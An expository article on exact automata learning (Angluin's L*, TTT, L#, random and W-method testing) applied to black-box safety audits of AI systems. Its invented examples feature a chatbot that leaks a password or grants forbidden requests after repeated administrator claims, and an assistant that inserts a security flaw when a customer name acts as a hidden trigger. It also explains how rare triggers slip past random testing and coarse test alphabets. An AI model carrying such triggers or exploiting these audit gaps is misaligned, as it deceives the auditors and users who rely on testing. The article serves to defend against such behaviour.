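# Angluin's minimally adequate teacher as a model for safety audits of AI systems by chosen queries

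## What is a minimally adequate teacher, and who plays it in an audit?

Exact learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples and answers. The learner asks questions about an unknown object and must produce a complete and correct description of it. Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) showed that a learner can identify an unknown finite-state machine exactly, with a manageable number of questions, if somebody correctly answers two kinds of question about it. She called a source of such answers a minimally adequate teacher.

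In a safety audit of an AI system, the auditor often has only black-box access, which means access to the system's inputs and outputs but not its internals. The auditor chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and tries to infer how the system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Angluin's model defines this task precisely enough to prove how many questions it takes and which kinds of answer it requires.

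### The two queries

Angluin (1988) set out the general game in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The target is a fixed set of items from a universe of possible items, and the learner does not know which items are in it. The learner knows the hypothesis class, which is the collection of sets that the target might be, and gets all further information from queries.

In a membership query, the learner chooses one item and asks whether it belongs to the target, and the teacher answers yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is right everywhere. The teacher answers yes if it is, and otherwise answers no and gives a counterexample, an item on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

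Angluin uses poker as an illustration. The items are pairs of hands, and the target is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A learner who does not know the rules might make a membership query by asking whether a certain hand with a pair of twos beats a certain hand with a pair of jacks. The answer is no. The learner might then make an equivalence query by proposing that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this rule with a pair of hands that satisfies it but in which the first hand loses, such as the twos against the jacks, or with a pair that does not satisfy it but in which the first hand wins, such as a hand whose best card is a queen against one whose best card is a jack.

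The learner does not choose which counterexample the teacher returns, so a successful method must work with any of them. Success also requires exact identification, which means that the procedure always halts and outputs one description that is exactly correct.

### Finite automata

In the 1987 result, the items are sequences of symbols, and the hypothesis class contains every behaviour that a finite automaton can produce. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time. Its standard definition has five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols (the alphabet), a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. The sequences it accepts make up its language, and a language that some finite automaton accepts is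 called a regular language.

In an invented example, a chatbot guards a password, and its users send two types of message, an ordinary question (*q*) and a claim to be the system's administrator (*p*). The chatbot reveals the password in reply to the second consecutive claim and to each further claim until it receives an ordinary question. Three states are enough to describe this behavior.

| State | What has just happened | Next state after *q* | Next state after *p* | Password revealed? |
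|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no claim in the latest message | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | one claim | 0 | 2 | no |
| 2 | two or more claims in a row | 0 | 2 | yes |

The sequence *q, p, p* ends in state 2, so the verdict is yes. The sequence *p, q, p* also contains two claims, but it ends in state 1, so the verdict is no. If an auditor guessed that any two claims release the password, *p, q, p* would be a counterexample.

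A state summarizes the past, keeping only what matters for future verdicts. Two histories *u* and *v* belong to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when every continuation *z* gets the same verdict after *u* as after *v*. In the example, the empty history and the history *p* both have the verdict no, but appending *p* to each gives different verdicts, so they need different states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if this rule sorts its histories into finitely many groups, and the smallest automaton has one state for each group.

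A chatbot replies at every turn, so in practice a closer model is the Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output at each step. Even a tiny Mealy machine can have history-dependent behaviour that short tests miss. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017), a survey of how engineers apply these methods to software and hardware, gives an example with three states and inputs *a* and *b*. Its outputs match those of a single-state machine on every test of one or two inputs, and first differ on the sequence *b, b, a*.

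### Why "minimally" adequate

Angluin's algorithm L\* uses both kinds of query to find the smallest automaton for the target in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. No method can do this with only one kind of query.

A password illustrates why learning from membership queries alone can be impractical. An automaton that accepts one secret string of *n* bits and rejects everything else needs only *n* + 2 states, but there are 2ⁿ possible secrets, and each failed attempt rules out only one. For a 40-bit secret, the automaton has 42 states, and the learner may have to try about a trillion strings. The learner can find the secret with one equivalence query by proposing that the machine accepts nothing, because the only possible counterexample is the secret itself.

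*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proved that equivalence queries alone are also not enough to learn automata efficiently. A learner with unlimited time could propose every automaton in turn, but a learner with limited time needs informative counterexamples. Angluin constructed families of targets in which, for any hypothesis of reasonable size, a truthful teacher can choose a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes too little progress.

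The password case matters most for safety work. "This model never does *X*" is a hypothesis about every possible input, and the most valuable reply is an input on which the model does *X*. In Angluin's game, the teacher must return such an input, if one exists, when the learner proposes the hypothesis.

### The roles in an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) presents a mathematical theory of audits for two simple kinds of model, linear classifiers and decision trees. In this theory, "the auditor is the learner", and a data scientist who holds a confidential model answers queries about it. The auditor receives a label and an explanation of that label for each chosen input, but cannot make equivalence queries.

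Here the "learner" is the auditor, and the target is the behaviour of the audited model. This differs from ordinary talk about machine learning, where the AI system is the learner. The model's own training is not part of the setup.

| Angluin's game | A safety audit |
|---|---|
| learner | the auditor |
| target | the audited model's behaviour, as the auditor has defined it |
| item | a sequence of message types |
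| membership query | a fresh run on chosen messages, followed by a yes-or-no label |
| equivalence query | a claim about the model's behaviour on all inputs, which nobody can confirm |
| counterexample | an interaction in which the model departs from the auditor's hypothesis |

The audited model is only part of the teacher. To answer a membership query, the auditor starts a fresh session, sends the chosen messages and collects the output. A person or a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) then decides whether the behaviour occurred. The teacher's answer includes both the output and this label, so an incorrect label makes the answer wrong even if the model behaved perfectly consistently.

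An audit has no one to answer equivalence queries, which are the other half of the teacher's job. Answering one requires knowing how the model behaves on every input, and anyone who knew that would not need the audit. The developer has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, but these are far from a description that could be checked against a hypothesis. Angluin noted the same difficulty with human teachers in 1988. A domain expert can reasonably be asked to classify single cases, but correct answers to equivalence queries may be too much to expect. An auditor has to use finite batches of tests instead, which can produce a counterexample but cannot by themselves prove that none exists.

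### From open-ended messages to an alphabet

Angluin's learner knows the alphabet before its first query, but an auditor has to build one. There is no limit to the variety of messages people can type into a chatbot, or of commands an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) can issue. The auditor must sort them into finitely many types and be able to produce a real message of each type.

Engineers who learn models of network software put a component that Vaandrager calls a mapper between the learner and the system. It turns each abstract symbol into a valid message and each response into an abstract output. People usually write the mapper by hand, which Vaandrager warns can take several rounds and expert knowledge of the system. In 2017 he put the practical limit at roughly 100 input types. Turning symbols into messages can be harder than turning responses into outputs. In Angluin's 1988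 medical example, a learning system may identify which features of a tumour to ask about but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that shows them.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do the sorting. They studied an AI agent that looks for security holes by trying to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. The language model proposed categories for the agent's commands and the computer's responses, merged categories that meant the same thing, and assigned each recorded step to a pair of them. From 20 runs on one machine, the researchers learned a small probabilistic model. In this model, once the agent had seen that it could take administrator rights, it did so immediately 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The work is a proof of concept and covers only part of Angluin's game, because the researchers learned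 from recordings and did not choose inputs to test a hypothesis.

The auditor also has to define the behaviour precisely enough for a yes-or-no answer. A small change in wording can change the target automaton even though the chatbot stays the same. In the password example, the question was whether the chatbot reveals the password in its latest reply. If the auditor instead asks whether it has revealed the password at any point so far, state 2 becomes permanent, because no later question can undo a disclosure.

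An alphabet is too coarse if it uses one symbol for inputs to which the model responds differently. Suppose an auditor uses one symbol for "asks for login code", but the audited model inserts a security flaw only if the request names a particular customer. The customer's name is a trigger, an input feature that must be present for a hidden behaviour to appear. If only some of the auditor's concrete messages include the name, the same symbol sometimes gets the answer yes and sometimes no. Vaandrager gives the example of a queue that refuses duplicates. If the alphabet records only "push an item", and not which item, the second push sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the learner cannot see why. The remedy is to split the symbol in two, so that inputs with different responses have different symbols.

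The more dangerous case gives no such sign. If the auditor writes every login request from one template that never names the customer, the answers all agree. The auditor can then learn an automaton that is correct for every sequence tested through that template but omits the flaw.

### What the guarantees assume

This is a template for audits, not an established practice. Nobody routinely audits frontier models by running L\*. In 2022, Yadav and colleagues described the auditing of machine-learning models as somewhat ad hoc, usually done by assembling a separate test set. How far Angluin's theorem applies to a given audit depends on five assumptions.

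- The target is fixed. The audited model must stay the same from the first query to the last, and so must everything around it that affects its outputs, such as the developer's standing instructions, the tools and the filters.

- The answers are correct. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, which contains a computer-checked proof of the algorithm, define the membership query as a function from sequences to yes or no, so one sequence cannot receive two answers. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not fit this definition. Neither does a labeller who cannot decide. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, allow the teacher to answer "don't know", but their learner then looks for any one of the languages in a permitted class, since there is no longer a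 single target to find.

- Every query begins from the same starting state. For a chatbot this can be as simple as a new conversation with memory switched off. For an agent that edits files or sends messages, the auditor has to restore the whole environment.

- The target lies in the hypothesis class. If conversations have a maximum length and the model's replies are deterministic, this holds trivially, because a finite set of possible conversations always has some finite automaton. That automaton may be astronomically large, so what an auditor needs is a small one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) offers some encouragement: its authors extracted compact machines from the recorded runs of language-model agents, used them to predict next steps and failures, and named safety auditing as a possible application. Recorded runs mostly show what an agent commonly does, however, and a rare trigger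 may never occur in them.

- Somebody supplies counterexamples. Mascherbauer and Aichernig split this assumption in two. If every counterexample the teacher returns is genuine, L\* is certain to halt, and its final automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. For that automaton to be correct, the teacher must also never approve a wrong hypothesis. Their own demonstration teacher, which tries 500 random sequences, cannot promise this, and an auditor who relies on a finite batch of tests is generally in the same position. In the password example, if the tests never include two claims in a row, L\* halts with a single state and the verdict that the chatbot never reveals the password.

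## How does L* work out a behaviour from chosen probes?

L\* groups histories into states. The auditor starts with one state for all histories and splits a state only when the audited model's answers require it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories belong in different states exactly when some continuation gets a yes after one and a no after the other.

An auditor cannot try every continuation, so L\* uses a short list of them, called follow-up tests, which the auditor extends as the work goes on. For each history, the auditor runs the history followed by each test and records the verdicts. The tutorial *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) treats these verdicts as the history's fingerprint. If two fingerprints differ, the histories must lead to different states, because the test on which they differ is the kind of continuation the theorem requires. If two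 fingerprints are equal, the histories may still lead to different states, since an untried test might separate them. L\* provisionally gives them the same state, and every error in its hypotheses comes from doing this before a separating test has been found.

### The observation table

The auditor keeps the answers in an observation table, with a row for each history and a column for each follow-up test. Each cell holds the verdict on the history followed by the test, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Different cells can stand for the same sequence, and one membership query fills them all. For example, the history *a* with the test *a* and the history *aa* with the empty test both give the sequence *aa*.

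Each upper row is a history that stands for a state. For each upper row and each message type, a lower row extends the history by one message of that type and shows where the state leads next. The table starts with one upper row and one column, both for the empty sequence, ε.

The table has to meet two conditions before the auditor can read an automaton from it.

- It is closed if the answers in every lower row already occur in some upper row. If they do not, some message leads to a state that the automaton would lack. The auditor moves that history to the upper rows and adds its extensions below.

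- It is consistent if any two upper rows with equal answers still have equal answers after both histories receive the same further message. If they do not, one state would have two different successors for one message. The auditor adds a column for that message followed by the test that exposed the difference.

Each distinct pattern of answers in the upper rows then becomes a state, and the pattern for ε is the starting state. To find where message *x* leads from the state of history *s*, the auditor looks up the row for *s* followed by *x* and takes the state with the same pattern. A state is accepting if its entry in the ε column is 1.

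The auditor proposes this automaton in an equivalence query. If the answer is a counterexample, Angluin's original procedure adds it and all its prefixes (the sequences that begin it) as upper rows. The auditor fills the new cells, restores the two conditions and proposes the next automaton.

### The two-claims example

Suppose users send an assistant two types of message, *a* (a claim to be an administrator) and *b* (anything else). The assistant grants a forbidden request exactly when the last two messages were both *a*. This is the password chatbot example with different letters. The auditor knows the two message types but not the rule.

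The first table takes three membership queries: an empty session, a single claim and a single ordinary message.

| Part | History | ε |
|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 0 |
| lower | *a* | 0 |
| lower | *b* | 0 |

The table is closed because both lower rows match the upper row, and it is consistent because it has only one upper row. The resulting automaton has one state, which does not accept, and both message types lead back to it. This automaton represents an assistant that never grants the request.

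That hypothesis is false, yet it fits every probe the auditor has made. A thousand more sessions would also have fitted it if none had ended in two claims. The table passes both of its internal tests, but these show only that the auditor's answers can be turned into an automaton, not that they cover the behaviour.

The equivalence query exposes the error when the teacher rejects "never grants" and returns the counterexample *aa*. The auditor adds *a* and *aa* to the upper rows, which takes four new queries (*aa*, *ab*, *aaa* and *aab*). At this point, the table consists only of the ε column below.

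| Part | History | ε | *a* (added next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| upper | *a* | 0 | 1 |
| upper | *aa* | 1 | 1 |
| lower | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| lower | *ab* | 0 | 0 |
| lower | *aaa* | 1 | 1 |
| lower | *aab* | 0 | 0 |

The histories ε and *a* have the same entry in the ε column, but their answers differ after one more claim. Adding it turns ε into *a*, with the answer 0, and *a* into *aa*, with the answer 1. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the auditor adds the column *a*, which takes another four queries (*ba*, *aba*, *aaaa* and *aaba*). The upper rows now have three different patterns, and every lower row matches one of them.

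| State | Representative history | Next after *a* | Next after *b* | Grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (start) | ε | 01 | 00 | no |
| 01 | *a* | 11 | 00 | no |
| 11 | *aa* | 11 | 00 | yes |

The teacher accepts this automaton. The run took 11 distinct membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. An auditor who can read the assistant's reply to every message needs fewer sessions, because one conversation also answers the query for each of its prefixes. The four conversations *aaaa*, *aaba*, *aba* and *ba* cover every membership query except the empty session, which requires no messages.

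If the auditor had added *aa* as a row without its prefix *a*, the table would have been closed and consistent at once. The automaton would have had a granting state, but no sequence of messages would have reached it, so the prediction would still have been "never grants". Mascherbauer and Aichernig found the same failure in a small example when they tried dropping the requirement that every prefix of an upper row is also an upper row.

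### Why each counterexample adds a state

When a table is closed and consistent, the automaton built from it is the smallest one that agrees with all its entries. Any automaton that agrees with the entries but behaves differently on some input has more states. The proof that L\* finishes depends on these two facts.

Suppose the current hypothesis has five states and the teacher returns a counterexample. The auditor never deletes an answer, so the next hypothesis still agrees with all the old entries. It also gives the right verdict on the counterexample, which the old hypothesis did not, so the two behave differently and the next hypothesis must have at least six states.

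Two rows in the table differ only if some test separates their histories, which means those histories lead to different states of the true automaton. If that automaton has *n* states, the table can never contain more than *n* distinct rows. The first hypothesis has at least one state and each counterexample adds at least one more, so the teacher can return at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and the auditor makes at most *n* equivalence queries.

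The table also shows where the extra state comes from. Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved that adding a genuine counterexample and its prefixes always makes the table inconsistent. If the table stayed consistent, we could extend the prefix one message at a time and show that each prefix's row matches the state the old hypothesis assigns to it. But for the complete counterexample, the row's ε entry is the audited model's real verdict and the state's ε entry is the predicted one, and these differ by the definition of a counterexample. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds a column that splits a state, as column *a* did above.

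### Finding the one wrong step

Adding every prefix of a long counterexample wastes queries. Suppose the teacher had refuted "never grants" with six ordinary messages followed by two claims, *bbbbbbaa*. All eight non-empty prefixes would have become upper rows, six of them duplicates of the starting state. L\* would have reached the same three-state automaton after 29 distinct membership queries instead of 11.

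*Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) introduced a way to extract a single useful test from a counterexample. The auditor looks up the state that the hypothesis assigns to the first *i* messages, replaces those messages with that state's representative history, leaves the remaining messages unchanged, and queries the combined sequence.

With *i* = 0, the counterexample is unchanged, so the answer is its true verdict. With *i* equal to the full length, only a representative history remains, and its verdict is the one that the hypothesis wrongly predicted for the counterexample. These two answers differ, so the answer must change between some value of *i* and the next. Stan and colleagues call this position a breaking point. At that step the hypothesis sends a history to the wrong state, and the messages after the step are a follow-up test that proves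 the error.

The auditor finds the flip by binary search. She queries the middle position, keeps the half whose ends disagree, and repeats. The search takes about log₂ *m* queries for a counterexample of length *m*.

For *bbbbbbaa*, the hypothesis has one state, with the representative ε, so replacing the first *i* messages just deletes them.

| Messages replaced | Sequence queried | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
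| 4 | *bbaa* | yes |
| 6 | *aa* | yes |
| 7 | *a* | no |

The flip comes at the seventh message. Only the message *a* comes after it, so the new column is the same as before. The finished table needs its usual 11 queries, and the search has already made two of them, so the total is 12.

With Rivest and Schapire's shortcut, a counterexample always adds a state, but the learner may need several rounds with the same counterexample before it predicts it correctly. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give an example where the target accepts a string when its number of *b*s leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4. The first hypothesis accepts nothing, and the teacher returns *bbb*. The second hypothesis has two states but still accepts nothing, so *bbb* refutes it too. The learner then reaches the correct four states. An auditor should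 therefore test each new hypothesis on the old counterexamples first. This problem cannot occur in Angluin's original version, because the counterexample is itself a row in the table.

### How many probes it takes

Let *n* be the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, *k* the number of message types and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. In Angluin's version, closing the table adds at most *n* upper rows, and the counterexamples add at most *m*(*n* − 1). Each upper row adds *k* lower rows. Every new column splits a state, so there are at most *n* columns. L* therefore makes at most (*k* + 1) · *n* · (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) membership queries, on the order of *k·m·n²*.

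With Rivest and Schapire's method, the upper rows are all different, so there are at most *n* of them. The bound falls to (*k* + 1)·*n*² for the table plus *n*·log₂ *m* for the searches, which is on the order of *k·n² + n*·log *m*.

Consider an invented audit of a larger system: 50 states, 20 message types and counterexamples of up to 100 messages.

| Method | Equivalence queries, at most | Membership queries, at most | Time at ten seconds per query |
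|---|---|---|---|
| Angluin's original L\* | 50 | 5,197,500 | about 20 months |
| with Rivest and Schapire's search | 50 | 52,850 | about 6 days |

Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples both figures, and doubling the number of message types roughly doubles them. Doubling the length of the counterexamples doubles the first figure but adds only 50 queries to the second. Both figures are upper bounds, and real runs can take far fewer queries. In the two-claims example, the original bound is 63 queries and the run took 11.

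Some queries are much longer than others, so Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, also count individual input symbols. The best known algorithms need on the order of *k·m·n²* + *n·m*·log *m* symbols, which is around five million messages for the larger audit. Long counterexamples still add many messages even with the binary search, because their endings can become follow-up tests that the auditor has to run after many histories.

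Better bookkeeping can reduce these numbers only so far. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, point out that the learner needs a minimum amount of information to single out one automaton among exponentially many. For 50 states and 20 message types, there are roughly 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ different behaviours. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so an auditor relying on membership queries would need at least about 5,500, a tenth of the second figure in the table.

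Fica and Otop reduce the number of probes further by using what the auditor already knows. They state this knowledge as rules for rewriting one sequence into another with the same verdict, and their program infers an answer from the rules whenever it can. In the two-claims example, anything before an ordinary message is irrelevant, so the rules can shorten both *ab* and *bb* to *b* wherever they occur. The auditor can then infer 4 of the 11 answers and has to run only 7 probes.

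A false rule can stop the algorithm from learning the target. For example, if the auditor adopted the harmless-sounding rule that repeating a claim changes nothing, they would infer the answer for *aa* from the answer for *a* and record a no for the sequence that triggers the flaw.

### Why membership queries alone are not enough

Without equivalence queries, the auditor cannot tell when to stop. If the longest session in any finite set has 30 messages, an assistant that behaves as observed for 30 messages and then grants every request from the 31st onward would have given the same answers, and it is also a finite automaton. Zetzsche (2023), in *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning*, traces this negative result to the automata theorist Edward Moore.

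An auditor with a trustworthy upper bound on the number of states can determine the behaviour by testing a finite set of sequences. Two automata that have at most *n* states each and behave differently must disagree on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 messages. An auditor who knew that the two-claims assistant had no more than three states could try all 31 sequences of up to four messages and be certain of the result. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with *n*. With 50 states and 20 message types, there are more than 10¹²⁷ sequences of up to 98 messages. Zetzsche recounts that Angluin found a correct method for a known *n*, but in the worst case it too needs exponentially many membership queries. Conformance testing, which uses a hypothesis to choose the tests, can need far fewer of them, but its guarantees also depend on such a bound.

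The teacher's "no" helps the learner little without a counterexample. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without showing where they fail. The proof builds on the secret-password example. The teacher can say no to every hypothesis and every membership query without having settled on a secret, and each answer rules out at most one of the *kⁿ* possible secrets of *n* messages.

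An audit could easily have this weaker kind of teacher. A developer might tell the auditor that a description of the model is wrong somewhere but keep the transcript that shows the error confidential. By Wissmann's result, the auditor could still face an exponential search, however many such replies the developer gave.

### TTT and L#

Later algorithms keep the two kinds of query but change how the learner stores and uses the answers. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) reports that TTT, an algorithm by Isberner and colleagues, is widely considered the state of the art. TTT replaces the table with a tree of follow-up tests. To place a history, the learner starts with the test at the top of the tree, and each answer determines the next test until the path ends at a known state. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) calls this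 sifting.

In the two-claims example, the first test would be the empty one. The history *aaa* gets a yes and goes straight to the granting state, so the learner never has to query *aaaa*, which L\* needed to fill a cell. TTT also breaks down long counterexamples and keeps only the parts that carry new information, which gives it the lowest possible memory use.

In L#, which Vaandrager and colleagues introduced in 2021, the learner keeps a tree of everything observed so far. It calls two histories apart once the same continuation has produced different outputs after them. The basis is a set of histories that are all apart from one another, so each must stand for a different state. The frontier consists of the histories one message beyond the basis. For each frontier history, the learner tracks the candidates, which are the basis histories not yet apart from it. Wissmann sets out the procedure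 as four rules, and the learner always applies the first that fits.

1. If a frontier history has no candidates left, it is a new state and joins the basis.
2. If the learner has not yet seen the output for a frontier history, the learner queries it.
3. If a frontier history has two candidates, the learner extends it with a continuation that is known to separate those two. Whatever the answer is, it rules out at least one of them.
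4. Otherwise every frontier history has exactly one candidate, and the learner proposes the resulting automaton.

L# learns Mealy machines, which produce an output at every step. Such a machine needs only two states for the two-claims behaviour, one for "the last message was a claim" and one for "it was not", because it can output the grant on the second claim itself. Following the four rules, the auditor first queries *a* and *b* and proposes "never grants". After the counterexample *aa*, four more queries (*ab*, *ba*, *aaa* and *aba*) are enough to identify the machine. The total is six membership queries, although some of the saving comes from the smaller machine.

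In general, L# has the same order of query complexity as L\* with Rivest and Schapire's search. Vaandrager and colleagues found their prototype competitive with highly optimised implementations of older algorithms on standard benchmarks. Wissmann's computer-checked bound on the total number of queries of both kinds is (*k* + 1)·*n*·(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)·⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1. For *n* = 50 states, *k* = 20 message types and counterexamples of up to *m* = 100 messages, it comes to 53,908 queries. The bound holds even if the auditor sees only the model's last output in each session.

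All these methods assume that each query starts from the system's initial state, but Vaandrager and colleagues mention an algorithm by Groz and colleagues that works without resetting it. On benchmarks, the algorithm was competitive with a descendant of L\*, though its performance could vary enormously between machines of similar size and structure.

### The machine-checked proof

For almost four decades, people wrote and checked proofs of L\*'s correctness by hand. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's proof is, to the best of their knowledge, the first machine-checked one for the classical algorithm. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, and it applies directly to a program that runs. The code is about 2,400 lines long, and roughly three-quarters of it is proof.

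For a correct result, the teacher must still return only genuine counterexamples and never approve a wrong hypothesis. Mascherbauer and Aichernig showed that the teacher only has to reject wrong hypotheses with at most *n* states, since L\* never proposes a larger one.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig also proved that a result with exactly *n* states must be the correct automaton, even if the teacher's approval is unreliable. They tried their random-testing teacher on the language of sequences with an even number of *a*s and an even number of *b*s. The teacher found the counterexamples *bb* and *bab*, and the program stopped with four states. Random testing could not certify this result, but they already knew a four-state automaton for the language, so the matching size showed that the result was correct.

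If the membership answers are right, a wrong automaton at which L\* stops therefore has too few states. Every distinction between states in the auditor's final automaton is real, because some pair of probes got different answers. But the automaton can lack a further distinction, such as the one between a first claim and a second.

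## How can an auditor check a guess that nobody can confirm?

Without a teacher to supply counterexamples, an auditor has to look for them by sampling at random, running a systematic suite of tests, or searching where the hypothesis seems most likely to fail. Random sampling puts a bound on how often the hypothesis is wrong. A systematic suite can prove it correct if the audited model is not much more complex than the hypothesis. A directed search can refute the hypothesis, but finding no counterexample this way doesn't guarantee that it is correct or even that its errors are rare.

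### Random sampling

In 1988 Angluin described how to replace each equivalence query with a batch of random tests. The auditor draws inputs from a fixed probability distribution, runs them on the model and compares the answers with the hypothesis. Any input on which they disagree goes to L\* as a counterexample. If the whole batch agrees, the auditor accepts the hypothesis and stops.

The batch size depends on ε, the largest error rate the auditor will tolerate, and δ, the risk of accepting a hypothesis with a higher error rate. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε passes a single random test with probability less than 1 − ε. It passes all of *q* independent tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^*q*, which is at most e^(−ε*q*).

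L\* may propose many hypotheses, and every batch is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin's batch sizes therefore spread the risk, with δ/2 for the first hypothesis, δ/4 for the second and δ/2^*i* for the *i*-th, so the total never exceeds δ. Setting e^(−ε*q*) equal to δ/2^*i* and solving for *q* gives the number of tests that replace the *i*-th equivalence query:

*qᵢ* = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* · ln 2)

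The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a criterion that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query takes 369 tests, and each later one takes about 69 more than the last. The invented audit with 50 states could need 50 batches, or about 103,000 tests, which is roughly twice the number of membership queries it needs with Rivest and Schapire's search. Batch size does not depend on the number of states or message types, so the method works even when the auditor knows nothing about the model's complexity.

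A guarantee about the share of inputs can miss harmful behaviour that is rare. Suppose the assistant grants a forbidden request only after ten administrator claims in a row. The auditor tests it with random sessions of ten messages, each equally likely to be a claim or an ordinary message. Only one session in 1,024 consists entirely of claims, so the hypothesis "never grants" is wrong on about 0.1% of sessions, which is within the 1% tolerance. The hypothesis passes all 369 tests with probability (1,023/1,024)³⁶⁹, or about 70%, in which case the auditor misses the harmful behaviour even though the PAC guarantee holds.

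The auditor would need 3,067 random sessions for a 95% chance of catching it, and each additional claim in the trigger would double that number. For some triggers, no practical number of probes is enough.

In an example from Angluin's paper, a learner can satisfy the guarantee without finding out anything about the target, which is again a single secret string of *n* bits. The learner draws a number of random strings that grows only in proportion to *n*, and names the secret if it is among them. Otherwise it may name any string not yet drawn. This answer will usually be wrong, but it still meets the guarantee with high probability, because a secret common enough to cause many errors would probably have turned up in the sample.

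A small error rate is also a poor measure of harm. If the assistant held a million of these random sessions a day, it would grant the forbidden request almost a thousand times. A user who knew the trigger could get the request granted every time.

The auditor can draw the test sessions from a different distribution. Suppose half of them are drawn as before, and in the other half each message repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Nearly one session in ten now consists entirely of claims, so 369 tests are almost certain to refute "never grants". However, the guarantee for the original kind of session weakens from 1% to 2%, since only half of the tests are of that kind. The change works because the auditor suspected that repetition mattered, and a trigger of ten alternating messages would be even harder to find than before.

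### The W-method

Conformance testing replaces chance with a systematic suite built from the hypothesis. Its classic form is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow published independently in 1973 and 1978. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it, each test joins three parts:

1. a sequence that leads to one of the hypothesis's states, taken from a list that reaches all of them (the state cover);
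2. any sequence of up to *e* + 1 messages, where *e* is the number of extra states that the auditor wants to allow for;
3. a follow-up test, taken from a list that separates every two states of the hypothesis (the characterisation set).

The auditor runs every combination. If the model always answers as the hypothesis predicts, and the smallest automaton that describes the model has at most *e* more states than the hypothesis, then the model and the hypothesis agree on inputs of any length. Researchers call such a test suite *k*-complete, where *k* is the number of extra states allowed, here *e*.

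The length *e* + 1 follows from a counting argument. If the hypothesis has *n* states, the follow-up tests show that the state cover reaches at least *n* different states of the model, which leaves at most *e* others. While any remain unreached, some message sent from a state already found must lead to a new one, so *e* messages are enough to reach them all. The last message checks where each state leads next.

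An auditor who has run L\* already has part of this suite. The upper rows of the observation table are a state cover, the lower rows extend each of these by one message, and the columns are a characterisation set. A finished table is therefore the W-method's suite for *e* = 0. In the two-claims example, adding 12 queries to the original 11 would extend the suite to *e* = 1 and rule out every alternative with four states.

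Each additional state multiplies the number of longest middle sequences by the number of message types, *k*, so with *e* additional states there are *k*^(*e*+1) of them. The figures below are for 20 message types.

| Extra states allowed | Longest middle sequences | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 3 minutes |
| 1 | 400 | about 1 hour |
| 2 | 8,000 | about 22 hours |
| 3 | 160,000 | about 19 days |
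| 5 | 64,000,000 | about 20 years |

These times are for one starting state and one follow-up test. With 50 starting states, the time in the last row rises to about a thousand years, unless the auditor can run many sessions in parallel.

A systematic suite can do better than random sampling when the alphabet is small. The assistant that yields after ten claims has 11 states, ten more than the hypothesis "never grants". The suite for *e* = 10 contains every sequence of up to 11 messages. With two message types, 2,048 sessions cover all these sequences if the auditor reads every reply, and they are certain to catch the behaviour. Random sampling needs 3,067 sessions for a 95% chance of catching it. With 20 message types, the suite would need about 200 trillion sessions.

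### Which faults a suite can rule out

The W-method's proof holds only if the auditor supplies an upper bound on the system's number of states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, argue that there is typically no sensible way to set a small bound for a black box, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. For example, remembering whether the user has ever mentioned a certain name may double an assistant's number of states.

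The auditor can make an assumption about distance instead of size, namely that every state of the model lies within a few messages of a state that the state cover reaches. The set of machines that satisfy such an assumption is called a fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if it exposes every machine in the domain that differs from the hypothesis.

Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method's suites are already complete for these much larger domains. One of their examples is a 55-state, 13-input model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which manages network connections. Under the old theory, a suite that allows two extra states rules out faulty machines with up to 57 states. Their proof shows that the same suite also rules out faulty machines with up to 9,309 states, provided that every state lies within two inputs of the state cover.

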